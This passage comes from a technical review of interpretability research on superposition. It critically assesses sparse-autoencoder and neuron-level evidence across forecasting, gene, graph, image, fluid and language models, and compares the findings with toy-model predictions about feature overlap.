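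That answer relies on the main test, which can't detect much in half of the 32 networks because the layer contributes little for a dictionary to preserve. These 16 networks forecast the four ETT datasets, which record the temperature and load of electrical transformers. Setting the whole layer to zero raised their forecast error by a median of only 1.75%. On ETTh2 at 336 steps, removing the layer slightly improved the forecast, and so did either dictionary.

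Electricity is a much better test because the layer matters a great deal there. At 96 steps, the half-size dictionary kept about 97.5% of the layer's contribution with an average of 2.5 active latents, and the fourfold dictionary kept 97.8%. This is reasonable evidence that the forecasts depend on few directions in that layer. Traffic is less favourable to Yıldırım's conclusion, since at 336 steps the half-size dictionary lost about a quarter of the layer's contribution and the fourfold dictionary lost a tenth.

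The smallest dictionary, at half the layer's size, was also large enough to have one latent for every dimension of the feed-forward block that can affect the forecast. The block passes its result to the rest of the network through a matrix whose output is only as wide as the model, which is half as wide as the block, so at most half of the block's dimensions can affect the forecast. Sparsity still limits what so few latents can reconstruct, so the flat result is some evidence against many superposed features. Dictionaries of a quarter or an eighth of the layer's size would have been more informative.

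A more basic problem is that the test measures how much features help the forecast, but superposition describes how they are arranged geometrically. A layer can hold overlapping, readable features that have little effect on the average forecast error, especially if they are rare, and the theory expects rare features to share dimensions. The fourfold dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than the half-size ones, with errors between 5% and 48% lower. Yıldırım dismisses this improvement because the forecasts didn't benefit. The improvement could come from superposed features, though a larger dictionary would also fit a curved feature more closely.

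The edits to latents have a similar weakness, because a network with perfectly perpendicular features could respond to them strongly or weakly. The shifts weren't obviously small, either. They averaged about a tenth of the networks' typical forecast error, and nearly a quarter on Electricity at 336 steps.

To check whether the sparsity penalty was hiding features, Yıldırım trained 256 autoencoders with four penalty strengths. Weaker penalties let many more latents fire. For Electricity, the average number of active latents in the fourfold dictionary rose from 2.4 to 32.6 when the penalty fell by a factor of ten. But Yıldırım reports only the number of active latents for this check, so we don't know whether the larger dictionary would have preserved forecasts better under a weaker penalty.

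The study covers only the network's feed-forward block. Yıldırım argues that a lack of superposition there is informative because the block is the widest part of the network, where superposition should be weakest. This seems backwards to me, because finding superposition in the widest part would suggest that the narrower parts have it too, but its absence there tells us little about a residual stream with as few as 16 dimensions. The networks were also trained with 20% dropout, and Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduces their feature count.

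The one-layer networks described as "competitive" sometimes have much higher error than the published PatchTST. Yıldırım puts the difference at about 2%, but averaged over the seven datasets with published results, the networks' error is about 3.5% higher, and on ETTh2 at 336 steps it is 16% higher. Superposition may well be unnecessary on these datasets, but the success of the linear models is stronger evidence for that than the dictionaries are.

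### Large pretrained forecasters

Other researchers have trained dictionaries on much larger forecasting models, which learn from many kinds of series and then predict new ones without further training. If more varied data contain more features, these models should show more superposition. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained TopK autoencoders at six places in Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters and a width of 1,024. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents, with 64 active at a time.

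Chronos converts each value in a series to one of 4,096 tokens. A vocabulary larger than the model's width is good evidence that tokens share dimensions in a language model, but much weaker evidence in Chronos. Its tokens represent consecutive intervals on a number line, so their embeddings could lie along a curve in a few dimensions.

Mishra labelled latents by correlating their activity with known properties of artificial series, such as a trend or a sudden change of level. This labelled 60% of the latents in the last encoder layer, 26% in a middle one and 3–6% in the decoder. In the middle layer, 1,024 latents had the same label, an upward shift in level. They may distinguish shifts of different sizes and shapes, but it would be odd to count them as 1,024 separate features. The number of live latents also varied between layers of the same width, from about 390 in an early layer to 4,400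 in the last encoder layer. Since that width is 1,024, counting live latents would indicate superposition in the last encoder layer but not in the early one.

To test whether the model uses the latents, Mishra removed them one at a time, and all 392 removals made the forecasts worse. Mishra measured each increase in error against the model running on its original activations, so it includes the error from replacing those activations with a reconstruction. In the largest test, which covered 200 latents in the last encoder layer, the increases averaged 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing more latents, up to all 200, left the error almost unchanged, at 3.59 and then 3.58. Nearly all of the increase therefore seems to come from the reconstruction. Mishra takes the results as proof that every tested latent matters, but an irrelevant latent would have passed the same test.

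Some latents in the middle layer probably do matter. The median increase there was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, and reconstruction error alone can't explain that spread.

Two other studies report interpretable latents in models of this type. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo and colleagues (2026) found sparse latents that match coherent temporal patterns in Chronos-2. *TimeSAE* reports an explained variance of 0.79 for the forecaster MOMENT-1-large, with 99.9% of latents inactive. It also reports that adjusting particular latents changed the forecast in predictable ways.

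Yıldırım contrasts the large models with the small one. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the studies measured different things. Interpretable latents don't require superposition, and nobody has run the dictionary-size test on Chronos or Mishra's labelling on the small PatchTST. Weak responses to edits would also be hard to interpret in the large models, because several of them have redundant components in their middle layers, according to *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*.

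### Gene expression

Models of single cells are closer to language. They train on measurements of which genes are active in tens of millions of cells, and each input position holds one gene. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of two such models, Geneformer (width 1,152) and scGPT (width 512). Each dictionary had four times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active at each position.

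Kendiukhov concludes that both models are in massive superposition. For Geneformer, Kendiukhov argues that 82,525 latents represent as many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, or more than 70 per dimension. But that total adds up 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Each layer has at most 4,608 latents, or four per dimension, because Kendiukhov chose that dictionary size. Yıldırım's largest dictionaries also had four latents per dimension, nearly all of them live in most networks, but Yıldırım drew the opposite conclusion.

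The other argument is that 99.8% of Geneformer's latents are invisible to standard linear methods. Kendiukhov compared each latent's direction with the 50 axes along which the layer's activations vary most, and counted a match if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. But most features would also count as invisible in a layer with no superposition, such as one with 1,152 perpendicular feature directions. At most two of these directions can have a similarity above 0.7 with the same axis, because the squared similarities can't add up to more than 1. The 50 axes could therefore match at most 100 of the 1,152 features, and at least 91% would count as invisible.

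scGPT's vocabulary of about 60,700 genes is a better reason to expect superposition. Unlike the number intervals in Chronos, genes have no single order that would let them lie along a curve. If the model gives most of them distinct directions, those directions must overlap heavily in 512 dimensions. Liu and colleagues made the same argument for words, and it requires no dictionary. However, they also checked that every token had a direction of substantial length. The argument would also be weaker for genes if related ones share directions because they behave alike.

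The latents do reflect a good deal of biology. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activated each latent most strongly with five databases of known gene groups. At least one significant match was found for 52% of the latents in Geneformer and 31% in scGPT. Removing a latent in one Geneformer layer typically disturbed predictions for its own group of genes 2.4 times as much as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, but that experiment used placeholder values instead of real gene activity, so it is a weak test.

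The dictionaries did badly on cause and effect between genes. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. For transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes on or off, the test was whether the latents that changed were those for the genes the factor is known to control. Suppression changed at least one latent for 92 of 100 genes, so the model responds to the suppression. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested produced the expected pattern. Autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5, none of which were among the original 3.

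Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in the model, and that it learned which genes are active together but not which ones control the others. A separate analysis of the models' attention reached the same conclusion, which makes it plausible. The tissue experiment doesn't establish it, though, because it changed only the autoencoder's training data. A larger dictionary or a different L0 might have found more, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Matches with known categories can therefore be common even when the dictionary lacks the features a researcher most wants.

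### Graph networks with known features

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, come closest to testing the prediction directly. They used no autoencoder, and they knew in advance which features the task required. A graph network passes information between linked nodes and then pools the nodes into one vector for the whole graph.

In the first task used by Pertl and colleagues, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes have one of 16 types. The network has to report every type that appears on two neighbouring nodes. Each type does so in a little under 6% of chains, so on average about 0.9 of the 16 features are active per input. Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer and trained networks of three designs from 16 random seeds. They took the average activation for each type as its feature direction, then compared the overlaps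 between these directions with those between random directions and with the Welch bound.

Toy models suggest that overlap should shrink steadily as the layer widens, and that there is no need for any from a width of 16. The overlap did shrink at first, but around a width of 16 it rose again before falling for good. Pertl and colleagues explain the rise by the number of features. Narrow networks fail to learn some types, and extra width at first mainly spreads out the directions of the types they have learned. Near a width of 16, it goes to learning the missing types instead, which crowds the layer. Once the network has learned all of them, further width spreads the directions out again. This fits the general finding that narrow layers drop features, but the critical-width formula would have put full representation at a width of about 3. (It isn't meant for so few active features.)

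In the widest layers, the graph-level directions overlapped almost as little as possible. Before pooling, the directions for properties of single nodes often still overlapped as much as random ones, or more. There are 32 of these properties, two for each type, so their directions would need a wider layer to all be perpendicular.

The prediction fails more clearly on the second task. The network must detect whether a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. This requires four features, of which an average of 2.5 are present in each graph, and the layers have 16 dimensions. The theory predicts no superposition when features are this few and this dense. Yet in 41–88% of runs, depending on the design, at least two of the four directions before pooling had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9.

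Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how the network computes, not to a lack of space. The network detects a cycle by combining information from short walks along the links, and the walks that reveal a triangle largely overlap with those that reveal a square. The directions for triangles and squares were often nearly parallel, and so were those for pentagons and hexagons.

It is less clear whether this is superposition. The directions come from linear probes, and the direction that best reads a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds. Pertl and colleagues also accepted any probe that scored at least 0.60, where guessing scores 0.50. If two directions are almost parallel, the network may have one feature for something like "a short cycle" rather than separate features for triangles and squares. The experiment does show that overlap alone is poor evidence that a network has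 too many features for its space.

### Images

Image models have many possible features, most of them absent from any one picture, so the theory predicts a lot of superposition. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this describes DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on a layer of width 768. It explained over 88% of the variance with an average of 8 latents active per image patch.

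Most latents were sparse, but three were active across the entire dataset. These encode position, such as whether a patch is on the left or at the bottom of the image. A forecast that uses one average value of p would not capture this mixture of sparse and dense features.

The dictionary's directions also overlapped more than random ones, and far more than they would in an ideal arrangement. Some pairs were almost opposite and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. In the toy networks, opposite directions let unrelated features share a dimension, but here they seem to be two ends of one scale. Part of the extra overlap may arise because Fel, Wang and colleagues required every dictionary direction to be an average of real activations, which tend to cluster. They added this requirement to make training runs agree.

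Another difficulty is that one concept can occupy several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single latents with blocks, groups of directions that switch on together and can then take any combination of values. They first tested this on artificial activations made by adding together points from known shapes, including lines, circles and spheres. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of each shape's contribution on average, while the best-matching latent of an ordinary TopK autoencoder explained about 53%. One latent can only trace a line, so this comparison puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage. It shows that a single latent is the wrong unit for these shapes, but several latents together may still have captured them.

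On DINOv3, a newer model of the same family, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16. If that holds generally, comparing the number of concepts with the layer's width understates superposition. A layer of 768 dimensions has room for only 256 perpendicular three-dimensional concepts, so superposition would begin at a third of the usual threshold. Counting latents instead can overstate superposition, because an autoencoder may use many latents for one concept.

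InceptionV1, an older and smaller image network, has a well-known set of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Autoencoder latents divide the angles more finely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that a single block covers the full circle of angles, and that about 89% of the block's variation lies in three planes, or six dimensions. Neither the intrinsic dimension of a curve's angle, which is one, nor a count of latents would have predicted how many dimensions the angle takes up in the network.

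### Fluids and other scientific data

The theory's prediction is harder to determine for Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter physics model trained on 19 kinds of simulation to predict how fluids and similar materials move. Within one simulation, quantities such as pressure and velocity have a value everywhere, which suggests dense features. But features specific to one kind of simulation would be sparse across all 19, so almost any result could fit the theory.

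In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a dictionary of 22,528 latents, 32 of them active, on a layer of width 2,816. They used only simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. To find latents with a physical meaning, they looked for ones whose activity rose and fell with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy.

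That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 10% of all latents passed the significance threshold of 0.30. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set the threshold by shuffling the time steps, which removes any gradual trend. Real enstrophy and real latents both tend to change smoothly, so two unrelated quantities could easily pass. The latents also behaved inconsistently. Some tracked the boundary between fluid layers at one moment but not the next, or behaved differently in another simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found only intermittent structure that doesn't correspond to standard physical quantities.

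The failure could mean that Walrus has no features for those quantities, that those features aren't sparse, or that the dictionary missed them. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same approach to a graph-based fluid model to judge whether the model's predictions are trustworthy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also list dictionary work on protein and gene models, radiology and weather forecasting. These applications show that the method runs on many kinds of data, but testing the prediction about feature recovery would require independent estimates of how many features there are and how often they occur.

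### Which cases test the prediction

The table gives the width of the layer the researchers analysed. "Set" means they chose the number of active latents, so that number isn't an estimate of k.

| Data and model | Input | Width (m) | Active at once | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forecasting datasets, PatchTST | Patches of 16 values from a window of 336 | 32–256 | About 1–10 latents in the fourfold dictionary | Little superposition | Larger dictionaries barely improve forecasts; overlap not measured |
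| Varied time series, Chronos-T5 | Values in 4,096 intervals | 1,024 | 64 latents, set | More superposition | 3–60% of latents labelled, depending on the layer |
| Gene activity, Geneformer | About 2,000 genes per cell | 1,152 | 32 latents, set | Much superposition | 52% of latents match databases; 3 of 48 transcription factors respond as expected |
| Gene activity, scGPT | Up to 1,200 genes per cell, from about 60,700 | 512 | 32 latents, set | Much superposition | 31% of latents match databases |
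| Chains, graph networks | 20 nodes of 16 types | Varied | About 0.9 of 16 features | Overlap shrinks with width | It shrinks, rises near width 16, then shrinks again |
| Cycles, graph networks | One number per node | 16 | About 2.5 of 4 features | No superposition | Nearly parallel directions in 41–88% of runs |
| Images, DINOv2 | 261 tokens per image | 768 | 8 latents, set | Much superposition | Mostly sparse latents, a few dense ones, high overlap |
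| Images, DINOv3 | Image patches | 768 | Varied by the researchers | Much superposition | Concepts fill about three dimensions each |
| Fluids, Walrus | 256 × 512 grid, six time steps | 2,816 | 32 latents, set | Unclear | Intermittent match with known physics |

Only two of the nine rows, both for graph networks, test the prediction. In those cases the design of the data determines the number of features and their frequency, and the researchers measured overlap directly. The prediction was roughly right in one case, apart from the unexpected rise, and wrong in the other.

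The remaining seven fit the theory only after the fact, except for Walrus, which doesn't clearly fit or contradict it. Nobody had an independent estimate of n or k for these models. If larger dictionaries had improved Yıldırım's forecasts, we could have explained that by saying the time series contained more patterns than expected. The PatchTST row comes closest to a test, because the success of linear models gave a reason to expect few features before anyone trained a dictionary. But it would need a measurement of overlap to count as a test.

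Models of tabular data would be well suited to that measurement, though none of these studies covers one. A researcher could generate a table from a known set of factors, vary how often each is active, and compare networks of different widths. The network would also have to compute the factors in unrelated ways, because the cycle experiment shows that overlap can otherwise appear even when the network has enough space.

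Yıldırım's one advance prediction is that transformers trained on medical recordings, such as brain activity before a seizure, may superpose features, which the standard benchmarks don't require. Researchers have started to build dictionaries for clinical models, for example in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). To test the prediction, they would have to train networks of the same width on medical and benchmark data and compare how many labelled events a readout can recover from each.

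## Testing the prediction on language models

Text contains many things that are individually rare, such as surnames, chemical terms and programming idioms. The toy theory therefore predicts superposition wherever a language model has fewer dimensions than properties worth representing. Most of the recent dispute is about where in the model to look for it.

A language model's layers contain MLP blocks, each of which reads the residual stream, computes the activations of its own hidden neurons, and adds a result back to the stream. These two places have different widths. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each of the 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is

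a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the rescaled residual-stream vector, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron then adds a·d to the stream, where d is an output vector that stays the same on every input. Because u · x can be negative, a neuron can also push the stream in the direction −d.

### Sparse probing in 2023

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee and colleagues, was an early search for superposition in trained language models. For each of more than 100 labelled properties of text, they trained linear probes that could use only a few neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A property seems to have a dedicated neuron if a probe using one neuron does as well as a probe using many, whereas the information is spread out if accuracy climbs as the probe gets more neurons.

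In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text. In the early layers, no single neuron was dedicated to a phrase such as "social security". Several neurons each fired on the phrase and on many unrelated ones, but together they identified it well. For example, if three neurons all fire on a rare phrase, and each independently fires on 1% of other tokens, any one of them is a poor detector of the phrase, but all three fire together on only one in a million other tokens.

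Superposition in neurons would look like this, but the study didn't show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with thousands of neurons could easily represent a hundred properties without superposition. The same pattern could also come from neurons that respond to something broader, such as one for government programmes and one for words that follow "social". *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes of polysemantic neurons: features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, features represented nonlinearly, and codes that combine several shared parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) still called superposition one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons.

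Liu and colleagues found the better evidence for superposition outside the MLP blocks, by studying token directions and how loss falls as width increases.

### The case for clean neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata published in October 2026, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the best-known example in 2019. In InceptionV1, the image network with the curve neurons, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

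Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed features because there were too few neurons, this change shouldn't have removed the mixing.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, not neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a small network has one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds of car. The toy theory accounts for the coarser neurons, because a network below its critical width drops rare features first, and each kind of car is rarer than cars in general. But the theory also predicts that the remaining features will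 share dimensions, and Cammarata found them in separate neurons.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), by contrast, provides weak evidence of superposition. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers found curve detectors for angles that no neuron covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. The evidence is weak because the additional detectors could be finer slices of one multidimensional feature. It also comes from the early layers, whereas Cammarata's architectural repair concerns the late ones.

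Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. These figures come from different models and scoring methods, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't show that neurons have changed.

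The measurements come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors, so this isn't an independent check. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. It tests whether the model's neurons are sparse, whether each has only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict their activations.

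- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.
- **Jobs.** They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also ran the analysis with random directions in place of neurons, as a control.
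- **Descriptions.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model could use it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that any such substitution could repair.

The sparsity result is impressive. If the model's loss is about 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise is roughly 0.06 nats. In Vompa's test on the smaller Qwen3-4B, replacing activations with a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.100 nats. The comparison is rough because the autoencoder had only 32 active latents, but using the neurons required no second network.

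Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

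The 1% figure bears on superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if two unrelated features shared a neuron, the neuron would have to add something of both whenever it fired for either, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such mixtures.

They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into the words that direction makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages the model's sensitivities over many positions in text, and that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. A weak second concept, or one with no word of its own, would be easy to miss.

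### What counts as one job

Counting each pole of a neuron separately hides one form of superposition, the opposite pairs that were so common in the toy networks. Someone auditing such a neuron by poles would find exactly one job at each pole and classify the neuron as clean. With Cammarata's percentages, a neuron could have about 2.1 jobs on average if both poles were always used for different things. The forecast depends more on how often both poles of a neuron are used for unrelated purposes than on the 90% figure.

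Much depends on how broadly a "job" is defined. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends an existing job to related patterns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the properties came to share a neuron, but they are still different properties of the text represented in one dimension. If later layers need to tell them apart, the layer may still be in superposition by the definition used here, which depends on overlap and readout regardless of whether the features are related.

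The choice of threshold also affects the count. A neuron for the ship *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata notes that including weak activations adds more of these related concepts. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons work best for activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare tornado mode. Scored by importance, this neuron has one function. But a score that gives little weight to rare modes is a poor test of the theory, which predicts that rare features are the ones that share dimensions.

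Average loss is insensitive to rare features for the same reason. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. A model could lose more than a thousand such features within the 0.06 rise. Keeping the strongest activations on each token probably preserves many rare features, but we can't confirm this from the average loss.

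### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts the Goodfire results as careful work and objects that they depend on the documents behind them. The point of interpreting a model is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen, so a description that works on familiar text may not be worth much. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on "glitch" tokens that provoke strange behaviour, on system prompts, and on jailbreaks.

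Superposition explains how the problem raised by this objection could arise. Bricken and colleagues' neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, but it would look like a clean dialogue neuron if tested only on English novels. A sample of text can show that a neuron responds to several kinds of text, but it can't rule out responses to kinds that the sample doesn't contain. The 95% detection score has the same weakness, because random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to something narrower, such as Colorado's sports teams.

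The opposite error is also possible. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic, but some of this polysemanticity, like the overlap the paper found in GPT-2, could come from what its labelled classes have in common.

A mixture-of-experts model narrows the text by itself, because each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons look unusually selective on those tokens. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens into groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on which token it is.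 Some of the selectivity is real, since a neuron never has to deal with tokens that don't reach it. Mixture-of-experts models are still a favourable case, both because of this routing and because they have far more neurons in total than they use on any one token. The toy theory predicts less sharing with so many neurons.

The same post repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, 17 of them without experts. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to remove, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The share kept fell with size in all four families of models without experts, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. The number of neurons kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, they had kept about 18% of the neurons, counting an always-on expert that they left untouched. Ranking all the neurons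 together reduced that share to 12%.

So the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept is not typical of language models. A neuron can fire often and still represent only one feature, so this doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models are polysemantic. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

### Neurons and the residual stream

If every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a single function that no other neuron shared, there would be no superposition within an MLP block's hidden layer, which has one dimension per neuron. But the 14,336 neurons of one block write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be orthogonal. By the Welch bound, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.013 or more.

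The whole model has 458,752 neurons, or 112 for every dimension of the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether output vectors mean the same thing at different layers, and found that the meaning stays roughly constant across most of them. The outputs of different blocks therefore share the same limited space. If later layers can still read many of the neurons' contributions separately, then clean neurons, taken at face value, are evidence for superposition in the residual stream.

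In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects that a model near its full capacity will usually have something like superposition in the residual stream and none in the neurons. One reason is that if features overlapped in both places, the interference would add up, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Another is that the residual stream is where space is short.

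The theory gives this some support. In Li and colleagues' model, each logical AND has its own unit, even though the stored features overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit showed that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. There is also weaker evidence than there first appeared to be from a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappears without that mixing.

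Linsefors's remaining reason is that VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into components, finds fewer live components in MLP blocks than there are neurons. This is suggestive, but the number of components may depend on the method's settings, as the number of latents does, and rare components are the easiest to miss.

The number of facts a language model knows is no better an estimate of n than the size of its vocabulary, because each fact may not need its own feature. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. A modest number of reusable neurons could distinguish a very large number of facts, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,000. People often argue for superposition in neurons on the grounds that language models know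 more facts than they have neurons, but this assumes that each fact needs its own feature.

Even if each neuron responded to only one feature, the connections between neurons would be hard to interpret. We can calculate how strongly one neuron directly affects a later one by comparing the first neuron's output vector with the second's input vectors. Because these vectors overlap in the residual stream, most comparisons give a nonzero number, even for unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call the useless or harmful connections among these interference weights. They point out that such connections would remain even with a perfect list of features. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

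The counts from inneratom-ai also show why neurons can't simply be substituted for features in the critical-width formula. The table gives the number of neurons needed per token divided by the number of MLP blocks.

| Model | Residual stream width | Neurons per MLP block | Neurons needed per block, on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 2,048 | About 780 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | About 4,600 |

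If each needed neuron were a separate active feature, one block of the small model would send 780 independently varying values through a 640-dimensional stream, and no readout could recover them all. Some of these neurons must therefore write the same thing, or things that later layers never separate. In the large model, the 4,600 values from one block would fit into the stream's 5,376 dimensions, but the model has 62 blocks.

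Autoencoders gave a much lower estimate of k, about 200 for Gemma-2-2B. The difference in model size is not the obvious explanation for such a large gap. Each feature may depend on many neurons acting together, or many weak features may fall below the autoencoder's threshold.

### Features that fill more than one dimension

All of these counts assume that a feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found exceptions. They grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. The days of the week lay around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did in another's. When they moved the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B around such circles while the models worked out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday, the answers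 changed accordingly, so the models use the circles to calculate.

The seven days of the week could count as seven features, one feature, or two dimensions. A forecast based on counting directions would use seven and predict crowding, because they lie in a plane with room for only two orthogonal directions. The cosine similarity between neighbouring days is cos(360°/7), or 0.62, and between neighbouring months it is 0.87. Either value makes the coherence of the whole set of features very high, however well separated the other features are. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' worst-case test would then guarantee a correct readout for only one active feature at a time.

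That conclusion depends on inputs that hardly occur. A single word doesn't name two days, so a threshold between 0.62 and 1 identifies the day correctly. The overlap is also useful, because it puts Tuesday next to Monday and lets the model count forward by rotating. Coherence can still serve as a warning if we measure it between groups of related directions and ignore overlaps within a group. An average like the one Nelson and colleagues use, taken only over latents that are active on the inputs they compare, comes closer to this measure than the maximum does.

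A dictionary could still identify the seven days correctly with seven latents, but those latents would not capture the order of the days. An analyst who read them as unrelated labels would not see how the model works out that Wednesday is two days after Monday.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, regards the circles as a mild exception because a linear readout still works on them. The paper constructs more extreme exceptions. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third.

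A network can behave like this even if its own features are straight directions. Let x be the amount added along one direction, and let two later units compute

A = ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2)) and B = ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 2, A is 1 and B is 0. At x = 3, A is 0 and B is 1. In a model with thousands of neurons, an optimiser searching for a direction that behaves this way has many thresholds to exploit. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations and autoencoder directions are no more clearly natural. That is a fair point about steering, but it doesn't show that the model stores its own features at different lengths along one direction, which would undermine a forecast.

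*Neurons Speak in Ranges* comes a little closer to that, finding that the activations for different concepts within a polysemantic neuron form separate ranges with little overlap. This separation is not evidence that the model uses the ranges, but if later layers do distinguish them, one direction carries several features and counting directions underestimates the number of features. A standard autoencoder latent fires on everything above its threshold, so no single latent could isolate a concept in a middle range.

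Both cases weaken one check on a dictionary, steering. If steering along a direction changes the output as expected, that shows the direction's effect only at the strength tested. The effect may differ at another strength or when the direction is combined with another.

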